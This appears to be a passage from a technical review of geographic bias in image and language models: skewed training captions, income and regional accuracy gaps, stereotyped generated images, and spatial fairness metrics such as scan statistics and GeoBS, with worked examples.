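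*AI Sees Your Location* reports that when the models guess wrong, they tend to place urban scenes in developed countries and suburban or rural scenes in developing ones. Skew within countries might explain why a model would mistake a village street in a rich country for one in a poor country, if most of the pictures it has seen from rich countries show cities. A shortage of photographs from poor countries would not by itself explain this error.

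## Places in image and language models

General-purpose image and language models learn about places mostly from captioned pictures and web text, which seldom include coordinates. To measure the geographic skew of this data, researchers have to work out which country each caption refers to, which they can do for "our hotel in Accra" but not for "our hotel".

### From a caption to a country

In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) did this for three collections of pictures with English captions: Re-LAION2B-en, DataComp1B and CC12M. Developers commonly use these collections to train models, including image generators such as Stable Diffusion. The researchers chose 20 common objects and scenes, such as houses, kitchens, roads, beaches and flags, and sampled up to a million captions for each from each collection.

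Place names are hard to match automatically. "Buffalo" may be a city or an animal, and both Britain and the United States have a Cambridge. Basu and colleagues therefore used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract any place names from the caption. A search of the gazetteer GeoNames then retrieves the ten closest entries and their countries. Gemini receives these candidates in its prompt and chooses a country, or none. A separate classifier discards pictures that don't show the object, since a caption about a house may accompany a portrait of its owners.

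On 5,000 hand-labelled web captions, 91 per cent of the countries the system assigned were correct, and it found 93 per cent of the countries it should have found. A system that often missed places in poor countries would create some of the skew it was meant to measure, so the researchers also tested it on 1,665 Wikipedia sentences about ten countries with small economies, including Botswana, Tajikistan and Yemen. In that test, 95 per cent of the countries it assigned were correct, and it found 91 per cent of those it should have found. Wikipedia sentences are tidier than most web captions, but simple word matching was right only 13 per cent of the time on the same sentences.

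### Which countries the captions name

The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0 per cent of the captions that named a place. Africa, which has nearly a fifth of the world's people, accounted for 3.8 per cent and South America for 1.8 per cent. Twelve countries were in the top fifteen of all three collections.

A country's share of the captions correlated with its total GDP at 0.82, which supports the first prediction, that coverage follows human factors. In Re-LAION2B-en, the correlation was 0.84 with total GDP but only 0.22 with GDP per person and 0.26 with population. Captions seem to follow the size of an economy more than the wealth of its people. It is odd that both of the other correlations are so low, because total GDP is population multiplied by GDP per person. Perhaps the United States, which has the largest economy and the most captions, largely determines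 the results.

Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, provide a check on this. They also correlated ranks, so no single country can dominate the result. They matched the captions of five collections, two of which Basu and colleagues also used, against lists of countries, nationalities, capitals and other cities. The average rank correlation with GDP was 0.78. Their method is cruder than Basu and colleagues' and put Iceland first in CC12M, with 10.2 per cent of the captions. This is probably a matching error, since Basu and colleagues found the United States and the United Kingdom in the lead. It doesn't affect the correlation, which leaves out countries with fewer than a million people.

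A dataset can be fair without having the same number of pictures from every country, since a landlocked country, for example, has no seaside to photograph. For eight of the objects, Basu and colleagues compared each country's share of the captions with its share of the real things, such as the world's houses or cars. They called a country underrepresented if its share of the captions was less than two-thirds of its real share. Re-LAION2B-en underrepresented 48 per cent of countries for houses and 34 per cent on average. The United States was consistently overrepresented, while Cambodia, Haiti and Zimbabwe were often underrepresented.

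The mix of countries depends heavily on the language of the captions. South America's share was 26.4 per cent in Spanish captions, and Japan was the most common country in Japanese ones. Developers who keep only English captions, as many do, therefore also favour some countries over others. Nayeem and Rafiei found that the US share fell from 20.0 per cent in English captions from Wikipedia to 8.5 per cent in a mixture of French, German, Spanish and Japanese ones. The rank correlation with GDP stayed at 0.74, but those four languages are spoken in several of the world's largest economies, so the test would probably have found a strong link anyway.

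Basu and colleagues also measured how varied each country's pictures were. Their measure, the Vendi score, starts from a table of how similar each pair of pictures is. If λ₁ to λₙ are the eigenvalues of that table after division by the number of pictures n, the score is

V = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

It estimates the effective number of different pictures. A hundred pictures with nothing in common score 100, while two unrelated pictures repeated fifty times each score 2.

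Countries with more pictures tended to have more varied ones, but the link was moderate, with an average correlation of 0.54 in Re-LAION2B-en and 0.67 in DataComp1B. Norway had more pictures than Mexico but less variety, because most of them showed mountains, views and bridges. Mexico's captions covered a wider range of subjects, including the police and migrants. The number of pictures therefore doesn't show what a model could learn about a country, and a varied selection may still be unflattering or atypical.

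### Captions that name no place

All these shares exclude captions that named no place, which made up 55 to 58 per cent of the English captions. That proportion varied widely by object. In Re-LAION2B-en, 17 per cent of captions for hotels, which have a reason to advertise their location, named no place, compared with 83 per cent for kitchens and 85 per cent for living rooms.

Only about 43 per cent of the captions were located, so the true shares could be very different. Africa's share of all the pictures would be 1.6 per cent if none of the unlocated ones came from there, and nearly 60 per cent if all of them did. For the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada together, the range is 21 to 78 per cent. The extremes are implausible, but the direction of the error is also uncertain. An American shop has little reason to write "United States" under a picture of a sofa, whereas a travel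 writer in Ghana would normally name the country. If that is typical, the unlocated pictures are even more skewed towards rich countries than the located ones.

Models that guess a location from the picture could in principle place images whose captions don't name a location. Basu and colleagues tested five such models on pictures whose captions did name a place, and when the best model gave a country, it was right 77 per cent of the time. These models also tend to be less accurate in less developed regions, so using them would add another skew. Even a caption that names Kenya doesn't show whether the photographer was Kenyan or a tourist, and geotagged Flickr photographs have the same problem.

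### Recognising household objects

*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (de Vries and colleagues, 2019) tested for the effects of geographic skew in models that name the object in a photograph. It used Dollar Street, a collection of photographs taken in homes around the world. Nayeem and Rafiei cite the paper among earlier studies that found regional disparities in performance. Dollar Street now has about 38,000 pictures of household items from 63 countries, each with the household's monthly income. GeoDE, a newer test set from 2023, has about 62,000 pictures of 40 kinds of object, supplied by crowdworkers in six world regions.

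*DataComp* (2023), which introduced the collection of that name, reported that models had a smaller gap between average and worst-group performance on GeoDE than on Dollar Street. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) found the same at a far larger scale in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*. They trained models of three sizes on 1, 10 or 100 billion captioned web pictures, unfiltered for language or quality. Every model processed 100 billion examples, with repeats for the smaller collections. The table shows the gaps in accuracy, in percentage points, between income groups on Dollar Street and between regions on GeoDE.

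| Model | Income gap with 1 / 10 / 100 billion pictures | Regional gap with 1 / 10 / 100 billion pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 32.5 / 29.9 / 29.0 | 4.7 / 5.5 / 4.4 |
| Medium | 29.7 / 29.8 / 30.4 | 3.2 / 4.0 / 2.8 |
| Large | 32.2 / 33.0 / 32.1 | 3.6 / 3.0 / 2.7 |

Wang and colleagues' income results only weakly support their conclusion that more data reduces disparity, since only the small model improved noticeably. The medium model's accuracy at guessing where a Dollar Street picture came from rose from 35.9 to 41.7 per cent as the training data grew from 10 to 100 billion pictures. It had evidently learned more about how homes differ between places, but its accuracy was no closer to being equal for rich and poor homes.

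The gaps on GeoDE are small partly because the test is easy. The large model got only 4.8 per cent of the pictures wrong, so a gap of 2.7 points is more than half its average error rate. GeoDE's contributors also needed a camera and internet access, so its African pictures probably include few from the poorest homes.

Newer models still perform worse for lower income groups. *DINOv3* (2025), which describes an image model from Meta, reports that the model performed 23 per cent worse in the lowest income group than in the highest. The difference between Europe and Africa was 14 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for the previous version. *STAMP* (2026), which proposes a way to predict how well models will do on unfamiliar data, found that better models were more accurate for every income group on Dollar Street, but improved by more percentage points for richer homes. Choosing a stronger model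 is therefore unlikely to close the gap between income groups.

Part of that gap may come from the labels. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) gives the example of a straw mat that Dollar Street labels "bed" because the household sleeps on it. A model that answers "mat" has recognised the object but is marked wrong. Such mismatches are presumably more common in poor homes, where people have fewer specialised things, so they make the measured gap larger than the gap in the model's ability to recognise objects. Someone using the model to find beds would still miss this one, though.

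### Stereotyped pictures

Image generators make a picture from a description. When a prompt names an object but no country, the picture tends to follow the geographic skew of the captions in the training data. In earlier work, some of the researchers from Basu and colleagues' study found that Stable Diffusion's pictures overrepresented the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and India.

Naming the country in a prompt creates a different problem, a lack of variety in the generated pictures. Basu and colleagues used an early version of Stable Diffusion to generate 250 pictures for each combination of object and country, with prompts such as "photo of a car in India", and compared them with real pictures that had short captions. Most of the generated pictures resembled some real picture from the country, but very few real pictures had a generated counterpart. The real pictures were 2.7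 times as varied by the Vendi score, a measure of diversity. The generated Indian cars looked old and dilapidated, while the real pictures from India showed all kinds of cars. The researchers saw much less of this for the United States.

The Indian example points to a stereotype rather than a gap in the data, because the training collection contained varied pictures of Indian cars and the model still produced a narrow selection. However, it is one example, judged by eye. The prompts were also less detailed than most captions, which may account for some of the lost variety, as Basu and colleagues acknowledge.

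*GeoDiv* (2026) compared four generators across 16 countries and ten kinds of object, using vision-language models to score how affluent and well maintained each scene looked. Pictures of India, Nigeria and Colombia consistently scored as poor and run-down. Newer generators produced less variety than older ones, and one of the newer ones, FLUX.1, made scenes that looked more affluent but very alike. A vision-language model may itself associate Nigeria with poverty, so its scores are weaker evidence than ratings by people who live there would be.

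### Wrong facts about places

Uneven accuracy on facts such as a country's population is a clear case of geographic bias in language models, because a wrong figure is plainly an error. *The silicon gaze* (Kerche, Zook and Graham, 2026) describes two studies from 2024 that reported this pattern. Manvi and colleagues asked models factual questions about places, identified by name and coordinates, and found less accurate answers where incomes were lower. In WorldBench, Moayeri and colleagues found more errors for countries with weaker economies, particularly in sub-Saharan Africa.

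The newest results agree only in part. *ListQA* (2026) tests whether models can recall lists of facts from Wikipedia. Models of every family and size did worst on Africa and Asia and best on South America, North America and Europe. South America's high score counts against scarce data as the explanation for low scores, if text about the continent is roughly as scarce as captions that mention it. However, the sample for South America was small, because 78 per cent of the questions concerned North America. For the same reason, poor results on Africa would barely lower the average over the whole test.

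*Around the World in 24 Hours* (2025) found no such disadvantage. On questions that combine clock times and places, Llama3-70B did best on African countries, and results showed no clear pattern by income or population. Most African countries have a single time zone and never change their clocks, which may make the questions easier. How the continents rank therefore depends on the subject of the questions as well as on how much a model has learned about each place.

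Some tests cover too few events in some countries to allow a comparison. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026), 38 per cent of five models' responses about Guinea were non-factual, compared with 18 per cent for China, 16 per cent for Japan and 12 per cent for Russia and the Soviet Union. Each of those figures is based on at least 50 historical events, but the United Kingdom's 23 per cent is based on two and Brazil's 4 per cent on one.

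Researchers can also check a model's predictions of public opinion against surveys. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) found that models were more accurate at simulating the values of people in Australia, North America and Europe than in Egypt, Jordan or Iraq. Accuracy rose with GDP per person, internet use and quality of government. These factors may explain only part of the difference between countries, though. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) also found higher error in poorer and less connected countries, but GDP per person explained only 11 to 27 per cent of the variation in error between countries, depending on the model, and internet access explained 8 to 24 per cent.

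### Low ratings of people

Manvi and colleagues found that models rated residents of richer places as more likeable, attractive and intelligent. A low rating can't be wrong in the way a population figure can, because there is no reference value to check it against, but it can still do harm if someone relies on it when choosing whom to hire or where to invest.

Between March and May 2025, Kerche and colleagues studied such ratings by putting 20.3 million questions to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They asked which of two places had, for example, smarter people, better bread or better vibes, and instructed the model to pick one. There were 311 comparisons at country level. For each, they asked about every pair of the 197 countries twice, reversing the order of the names, which took 38,612 questions. A country gained a point if the model chose it both times and lost one if the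 model rejected it both times.

When the model ranked countries by how smart their people are, every high-income country was near the top. Tunisia and South Africa were the only African countries above the middle, and Chad came last. In London, New York and Rio de Janeiro, the model tended to rank people as more beautiful in neighbourhoods with more white or affluent residents. Other rankings did not follow this pattern. Iran came first for poetry, Costa Rica came first for best vibes, and Brazil and Nigeria both ranked high for music.

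Forcing a choice makes these preferences look stronger than they are. ChatGPT usually answers a question about the best country with a long list of considerations. Kerche and colleagues also set the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to 0.1. At that setting, a preference of 55 to 45 between two answers becomes roughly 88 to 12. The rankings therefore show the direction of a preference but not its size.

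According to the University of Oxford's *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026), ChatGPT systematically favours wealthier, Western regions. The study's maps mostly fit that description, but Kerche and colleagues did not correlate the rankings with income or any other measure, and they describe their discussion as interpretive. They also argue that more data cannot remove the bias, because it is inherent in generative AI. They may be right, but their audit cannot test this because they had no access to the training data and did not retrain any model.

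Differences between models suggest that developers have some influence over regional bias. *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave ten models 100 questions that forced a choice between regions described as equivalent. Scores for unjustified favouritism ranged from 9.5 for GPT-3.5 to 2.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models' training texts probably overlap a good deal, so much of the difference may come from later training that teaches a model how to answer. Both models are now old, and a model that has learned to decline such questions may still contain the same associations.

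### Thin data, content, income or language

Models may perform worse on poor countries because their training data contains too little about them, or because what people write about them is negative or stereotyped. Other possible causes are language and household income, since objects in poor homes look different. A correlation between performance and GDP fits all four explanations. The few experiments that change one factor at a time are much more informative.

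In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) trained the same vision-language model on 10 billion captioned pictures from three versions of one web collection. The first version had only English captions, the second had captions in all languages, and the third had the same pictures as the second with the captions translated into English. The table gives accuracy on Dollar Street, GeoDE and ImageNet, a standard test whose pictures come mostly from a few Western countries.

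| Training captions | Dollar Street | GeoDE | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 48.5% | 91.8% | 70.4% |
| All languages | 48.8% | 92.0% | 66.8% |
| All languages, translated | 50.0% | 92.8% | 68.2% |

On Dollar Street, pictures from the rest of the web helped very little until the researchers translated their captions, so language was itself a barrier. The pictures mattered too. Compared with the English-only model, the model trained with translated captions was more accurate for Africa and South America and less accurate for North America and Europe. This matches the third prediction, that data from thinly covered places reduces the error there. Extra training cannot explain the pattern, because every model saw the same number of examples.

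Removing the English filter closed only about a sixth of the income gap in object recognition. The English-only model recognised 29.9 per cent of the objects in the poorest homes and 62.4 per cent in the richest, a gap of 32.5 points. The model with translated captions had a gap of 27.4 points. Poor households are also scarce in the part of the web that the filter had excluded, so a collection with many more pictures of poor homes might close more of the gap.

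*Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) ran a similar test. It translated all the captions in a collection, trained a model on the best 30 per cent of the pictures and captions, and compared it with a model trained on the best 30 per cent of the untranslated collection. Accuracy on GeoDE rose in every region, with the largest gain in Africa (5.5 per cent) and the second largest in Europe. Europe's gain would make sense if pictures with English captions had been displacing those captioned in the continent's other languages, and it is hard to attribute to poverty.

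Quality filters can have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues used an existing model to select 5 billion pictures that matched their English captions well. Compared with training on a random English sample of the same size, training on these pictures improved results on Western tests but lowered them on tests of cultural diversity. Since both sets were English, language cannot explain the difference. A model that already recognises Western scenes best probably scores them higher.

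DINOv3 learned from pictures without captions, so the language of captions cannot explain the gap in its performance between rich and poor homes. The labels in the test may contribute. The other possible causes are a shortage of pictures from poor homes and the greater difficulty of recognising what those pictures show. Comparing homes with the same income in different countries would help to separate the effect of income from that of place.

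For language models, *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of the place itself. The study took 440 prompt templates designed to elicit false claims, filled them with names from about 190 countries, and tested Llama-3.3-70B on them in eight languages. In every language, the model produced more misinformation about countries with lower human development. Because the templates were the same for every country, differences in wording or language cannot explain the pattern. It could arise because the training data contain too little about those countries for the model to identify false claims, or because false or negative claims about them are common in the data.

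Low ratings are better evidence for the influence of what the text says. Ratings were lower for poorer places, whereas a lack of information alone should make a model's answers about a country's people close to random, which is what Manvi and colleagues had expected. Nigeria's high rank for music also fits, since a modest amount of text can produce a high rating if it is mostly about famous musicians.

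A fifth explanation is that models treat every society as typical. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) asked four models to estimate how people in different societies would judge behaviour in 150 everyday situations. Errors were smaller for more developed societies, with correlations of −0.52 to −0.77. Those societies also tended to have less unusual norms and to distinguish more sharply between situations. After the researchers adjusted for both, most of the link with development disappeared, and in some cases all of it. Much of the error came from treating unusual societies as if they resembled the rest, though the first correlation alone would have suggested a shortage of data about poor countries.

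*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) found a similar fault in how models relate income to life satisfaction. Extra income raises life satisfaction more in less developed countries than in developed ones, but all four models tested predicted almost the same increase in both. They underestimated the effect in less developed countries and overestimated it in developed ones. This resembles the problem with metal roofs, which indicate poverty in one region but not in another, except that these models were given each person's country.

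## Measuring geographic bias in a model

The tests described so far measured bias in many ways, including accuracy gaps between income groups, R² by continent and recall in towns and villages. Two measures can rank the same models in opposite orders, and some give a good score to a model that fails everywhere. Rolf (2023), in *Evaluation Challenges for Geospatial ML*, points out that people read maps and act on them. An auditor should therefore decide which errors matter to the people using the map before checking which ones can be measured with the available data.

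### Group gaps and the worst group

The simplest method is to sort the test data into groups of places, such as continents, and calculate the model's score for each group. The auditor then reports either the gap between the best and worst scores or the worst score alone.

*Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2025) tested whether language models could fill in missing stretches of recorded journeys, and scored the answers separately for ten world regions. All seven models, which are now old, did worst in Africa. The table shows results for four of the models.

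| Model | Africa | Best region | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 33.1% | 81.1% | 48.0 points |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23.3% | 65.7% | 42.4 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14.2% | 51.7% | 37.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.9% | 64.6% | 53.7 points |

Llama 4 Maverick is the fairest of the four models when judged by the gap between regions, but this measure counts good results outside a model's worst region against it. GPT-4.1 is the fairest when judged by the score in the worst region. Somebody in Africa would surely prefer GPT-4.1, since it scores more than twice as high there as Llama 4 Maverick.

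Both measures rely on extreme values, which are sensitive to chance. GPT-4.1 scored best in South Asia, where none of the other six models exceeded 42.4 per cent, so its score there may be a fluke. Even if a model's true accuracy were 80 per cent in all ten regions, its best and worst measured scores would differ on average by about 17 percentage points with 50 test points per region, and by about 4 with 1,000.

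Test sets may also contain different kinds of items for different regions. *Towards Reconstructing Geographically Diverse Architecture with 3D Foundation Models* (2026) examined models that reconstruct the shape of buildings. The models did best on churches, so a region with many churches in its test set has an advantage. The study therefore also compared regions within a single type of building, and the regional differences largely remained. These differences correlated only weakly with the amount of data representing each region.

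Where no correct answer exists, an auditor can correlate the model's output with a characteristic of the place. Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Locating*, did this for six decision models, which give a probability for each label on a list instead of writing text. The models rated residents of 2,000 places on five qualities, including intelligence and work ethic. The bias score, which comes from Manvi and colleagues' earlier work, is

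B = ρ × MAD × α²

Here ρ is the rank correlation between the ratings and infant mortality, MAD is the ratings' average distance from their mean, and α is the share of questions the model answered. The MAD term keeps B close to zero if the ratings hardly vary. B was negative for every model on all five qualities, meaning the models tended to give lower ratings to places with higher infant mortality.

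### How boundaries change the answer

Group measures require someone to draw boundaries. Suppose four districts of equal length, A to D, lie along a road. A model is tested at 100 evenly spaced points in each district and gets 90, 50, 50 and 90 of them right, respectively.

| Regions | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| A and B; C and D | 70%, 70% | 0 points |
| A, B and C; D | 63%, 90% | 27 points |
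| A; B and C; D | 90%, 50%, 90% | 40 points |

The size and position of the regions used to compare accuracy can change how biased a model looks, even when the model and the test data stay the same. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. If each region contained a single test point, for example, every region's accuracy would be 0 or 100 per cent, and almost any model would look extremely biased.

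An unscrupulous developer could choose boundaries that make a model look fair, much as politicians draw electoral districts to their advantage. Even an honest developer can get a misleading result by adjusting a model until it looks fair under one set of boundaries. In *Fairness by "Where"*, Xie, He and colleagues (2022) trained crop-mapping models to perform evenly across four strips of land. The models became fairer on those strips, but their fairness improved less when the researchers divided the land in other ways. *B-Fair* (2026) cites their work as evidence that a fairness verdict based on any single partition is fragile.

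### Averaging over many partitions

Xie and colleagues proposed using many partitions at once. Their method lays a series of grids over the study area, with different numbers of rows and columns. It calculates the variance of the model's accuracy between cells in each grid, then averages the variances. An average of 0 means that all cells have equal accuracy in every grid. The highest possible variance for a single grid is 0.25, when the model is always right in half the cells and always wrong in the others.

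Dividing the road into two, three and four equal stretches gives variances of 0, 0.02 and 0.04, with an average of 0.02. This average reflects the weak middle, which the division into halves hid. The result still depends on which grids the auditor includes, but much less on any single grid.

The crop-mapping experiments covered about 6,700 square kilometres of California's Central Valley and used 24 grids of up to five rows and five columns. Two training runs of the same network had almost identical overall F1 scores (0.573 and 0.572) but recognised tomato fields well in different places, which could not be seen from the overall scores.

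However, an average score over many grids can make a fair dataset look worse than an unfair one when test points are unevenly spread. In *Auditing for Spatial Fairness*, Sacharidis, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2023) made two artificial datasets of 10,000 decisions, half of them favourable. In one, they assigned outcomes at random to real locations in Florida, so place made no difference. In the other, they scattered the decisions evenly over a rectangle and put twice as many favourable ones in the left half as in the right. Averaged over 100 grids, the fair dataset scored 0.0522 and the unfair one 0.0431, where a higher score indicates more unfairness.

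The Florida locations are clustered, so many grid cells contain only a few decisions. If the true rate is p, chance alone gives the observed rate in a cell with n decisions a variance of p(1 − p)/n. At p = 0.5, this is 0.05 for five decisions and 0.0005 for 500, so the sparse cells dominate the average. In an audit of a real model, the sparse cells would often be the thinly covered places, and the auditor could mistake a shortage of test points for bias.

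### Testing for more error than chance

Sacharidis and colleagues instead test whether any region differs from the rest by more than chance would produce. Their method, a spatial scan, comes from research on disease outbreaks. For any set of n test points of which p are right, the log-likelihood is

ℓ = p ln(p/n) + (n − p) ln(1 − p/n)

The score of a region R compares one accuracy inside and another outside with a single accuracy everywhere:

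Λ(R) = ℓ(inside) + ℓ(outside) − ℓ(everywhere)

On the road, districts A and B together score 0, because their combined accuracy equals that of the other districts. Districts B and C together score 41.

The auditor scores many candidate regions and keeps the highest score. Because the highest of many scores will be quite large even for a fair model, the auditor compares it with simulations. Each simulation leaves every test point in place, assigns right and wrong answers at random at the overall rate, and finds the highest score again. If the real score is higher than the scores from all 199 simulations, for example, the p-value is 1/200, or 0.005.

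Sacharidis and colleagues applied this method to 206,418 mortgage applications to Bank of America in 2021, of which the bank granted 62 per cent. On a grid of 100 by 50 cells, they found 59 cells that differed significantly from the rest. The highest-scoring cell was in northern California, where the bank granted 84 per cent of almost 8,000 applications. The cell that contributed most to Xie and colleagues' average was in Iowa and had only five applications, all refused, which could easily be chance.

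In a second experiment, Sacharidis and colleagues trained a model to predict which crimes in Los Angeles were serious. It recognised 58 per cent of serious crimes across the city but only 51 per cent in a part of Hollywood with almost 3,000 of them, one of five cells with a significant difference. This experiment is closer to geographic bias as defined here than the mortgage one because it measures the model's errors. Mortgage decisions are not errors, and applicants in one area may do better because of their incomes.

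Significance depends on both the size of the difference and the amount of data. With a tenth as many test points on the road, districts B and C would score 4.1 instead of 41, although their accuracy would be just as poor. The scan therefore avoids false alarms in sparsely tested places but can miss real bias there. With millions of points, it would flag differences too small to matter.

Lettich, Nascimento and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns*, add that nobody has established how much changes in boundaries affect the scan's results, and that Sacharidis and colleagues gave no rule for choosing cell size. They also object that both methods tie each person to one location. A lender's model that uses movement data might approve 40 per cent of people who regularly visit a certain place of worship, a discount supermarket and a particular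 housing block, compared with 60 per cent of everybody else. A test based on home addresses could miss this gap, so their version scans combinations of places.

### Why test places must lie apart from training places

All these measures rely on the assumption that the test errors resemble the errors the model will make in use. The usual random split between training and test data often breaks this assumption, because places near each other tend to be alike. If a survey covered 40 villages in one valley, a random split would put some of them in the training data and their neighbours in the test data. A good score would then show that the model can fill in gaps within the valley, but not that it works in the next province.

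The choice of evaluation method can greatly change a model's measured accuracy. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) cites a study of forest biomass in central Africa in which R² ranged from 0.53 to 0.14 depending on the method. For a global map of nematodes (tiny soil worms), R² was 0.46 with random splits and 0.19 with spatial ones. *Estimating the Prediction Performance of Spatial Models via Spatial k-Fold Cross Validation* (Pohjankukka, Pahikkala and colleagues, 2017) found that ordinary splits gave performance estimates up to 40 per cent more optimistic in three environmental applications.

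The common remedy is to hold back whole blocks of land for testing, as Herfort and colleagues did with their estimates of OpenStreetMap's coverage. But this can make a model look worse than it is. If the training points are spread randomly over the whole area, most places on the finished map will be close to a training point, so predicting distant blocks is harder than the task the model will be used for.

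Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend measuring how far each place on the map is from the nearest training point, then splitting the data so that test points lie at similar distances. If half the villages on a poverty map are more than 50 kilometres from the nearest surveyed village, half the test villages should be that far from the nearest training village. In simulations of forest biomass in the Amazon basin, this method gave reliable estimates of the map's accuracy when the training points were random, biased or clustered. It overestimated accuracy when the map covered a new region.

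Splitting the data at random into training and test sets probably hides part of the gap in accuracy between densely and thinly covered regions. Where training points are dense, nearly every place is close to one, so the test score is about right. In a thinly covered province, the test points are close to the few training points, so the test score may be much better than the model's performance in the rest of the province.

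### What GeoBS compares

The measures above each use a different definition of an unbiased model. *GeoBS* offers a common framework, five scores, and a program that calculates them.

The framework uses location maps, which show only where the test points are, and performance maps, which also show how well the model did at each point. The auditor then chooses a reference pattern, which is what the map would look like without bias, and a way to measure how far the real map departs from it. The usual reference for a performance map is the same right and wrong answers shuffled at random among the same points. Choosing a reference means deciding what counts as fair, so two auditors with different references can reach different conclusions about the same map.

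The program draws circles around points on the map, with radii from about 64 to 1,270 kilometres in the published experiments. It scores each circle and then averages the scores, giving more weight to circles with more test points.

Two of the five scores measure self-information, or surprise. A pattern with probability P under the reference has a self-information of −ln P, in units called nats. In the four-cell example used to introduce Moran's I, one random shuffle in twelve produced a value as high as the observed one, so the self-information of that result is ln 12, or about 2.5 nats. *Probing the Information Theoretical Roots of Spatial Dependence Measures* (2024) worked out the link between Moran's I and self-information. *TorchSpatial* (2024) used it to build the two scores, because values of Moran's I from different models' error patterns are not comparable.

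Unmarked spatial self-information (SSI) compares the test points on the location map with an evenly spaced background, and it rises when the points form a strong spatial pattern. It describes the test data more than the model, and on fMoW, the land-use collection behind FMoW-WILDS, it was between 546 and 547 for all five classifiers. Marked SSI uses the performance map and is meant to rise when right and wrong answers cluster.

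### Scores by grid, ring and sector

The other three scores measure spatial relative entropy (SRE). Each divides a circle into patches and compares the mix of right and wrong answers in each patch with the mix in the whole circle. The first uses squares, to show whether errors concentrate at a given scale. The second uses concentric rings, which would show whether a model gets worse with distance from a city centre. The third uses sectors, like slices of a cake, which would show whether a model fails on one side of a place, such as the inland side of a coastal town.

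If h is the mix in the whole circle and g_k the mix in patch k, the score is

SRE = Σₖ (nₖ/n) × D(h ‖ gₖ), where D(h ‖ g) = Σ h ln(h/g)

Here nₖ is the number of test points in patch k, and n is the number in the circle. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over right and wrong answers, and is zero when the two mixes are the same.

Suppose a circle contains 100 test points in two patches of 50. The model is correct on 90 per cent of the points in one patch and 70 per cent in the other, so its accuracy for the whole circle is 80 per cent.

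- For the better patch, D = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.044.
- For the worse patch, D = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) = 0.026.
- Each patch has half the points, so the score is 0.5 × 0.044 + 0.5 × 0.026 = 0.035 nats.

The better patch contributes more to the score than the worse one, so a high score could equally mean that the model does unusually well somewhere or that it does badly somewhere.

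This calculation follows the algorithm printed in *GeoBS*. The paper's formal definition reverses the two mixes, which gives 0.032 here. The difference is small in this example, but when a patch has no errors, the algorithm divides by zero and gives an infinite score unless the program adjusts the counts, while the definition gives a finite score. Some published SRE scores exceed 300, far more than one would expect from this formula, perhaps because the algorithm lists raw counts instead of shares. SRE scores are best used to compare models within a single experiment.

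The score also depends on overall accuracy and on chance. A gap of 20 percentage points gives a score of 0.035 when overall accuracy is 80 per cent but 0.020 when it is 50 per cent. By a standard approximation, chance alone would give an unbiased model an average score of about 0.005 with two patches of 50 data points each and 0.045 with ten patches of 10. On average, the unbiased model with ten patches would therefore score higher than the biased model in the example.

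### Dataset or model?

*GeoBS* reports that bias in task-specific models depended mostly on the dataset. The evidence is clearest for image classifiers, most of which also received coordinates through a location encoder. Their grid-based bias scores were 13.9 to 14.7 on fMoW but 1.7 to 2.1 on iNat2018, a collection of wildlife photographs. The grid squares were larger for iNat2018, which lowers the score, but when the paper used equal squares for one model, the fMoW score was still four to seven times as high.

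The paper suggests that models with coordinates fit the training data's geography too closely, so skewed data leads to skewed performance. But the classifier that received no coordinates scored 13.9 on fMoW and 2.1 on iNat2018, nearly the same as the others. Coordinates therefore cannot explain the difference between these datasets. It might come from the training data, the difficulty of the images or the layout of the test points.

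The choice of model mattered much more when the task was to estimate a quantity from satellite images. Grid scores for population density ranged from 0.5 to 18.7, depending on the location encoder.

For foundation models, *GeoBS* reports that bias depended more on the model. It compares CROMA and SatMAE, both pretrained on satellite data, and GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, on a version of fMoW with images from the Sentinel-2 satellites.

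| Model | Accuracy | Marked SSI | Grid score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.7% | 64 | 3.8 |
| CROMA, fine-tuned | 52.7% | 448 | 61.5 |
| SatMAE, fine-tuned | 64.8% | 16 | 2.2 |

CROMA's scores were also higher than SatMAE's on the other three datasets, which supports the claim. But scores also depended on the dataset. With squares of the same size, CROMA's grid score was 61.5 on these images and 0.25 on EuroSAT, a European land-cover collection. Three models are too few to show which aspects of a model's design make it biased.

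### How the scores can mislead

A model that fails almost everywhere can look fair because it has few successes that could be unevenly distributed. GPT-4o was wrong on 94 per cent of the fMoW images, yet its Marked SSI was only a seventh of CROMA's. Xie and colleagues similarly found that, by one version of the F1 score, the fairest of their eight crop-mapping models was also the least accurate overall. To avoid rewarding such models in training, they measured how far each cell's performance was from an ordinary model's average, so uniform failure counts as a large deviation.

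A low score doesn't mean a model is bad either, since SatMAE had the lowest Marked SSI in the table and the highest accuracy. On EuroSAT, however, fine-tuned CROMA was 97.4 per cent accurate with a Marked SSI of 97, while SatMAE was 74.3 per cent accurate with a score of 13. Although SatMAE's errors were more evenly distributed, it made about ten times as many, so most users would still be better off with CROMA.

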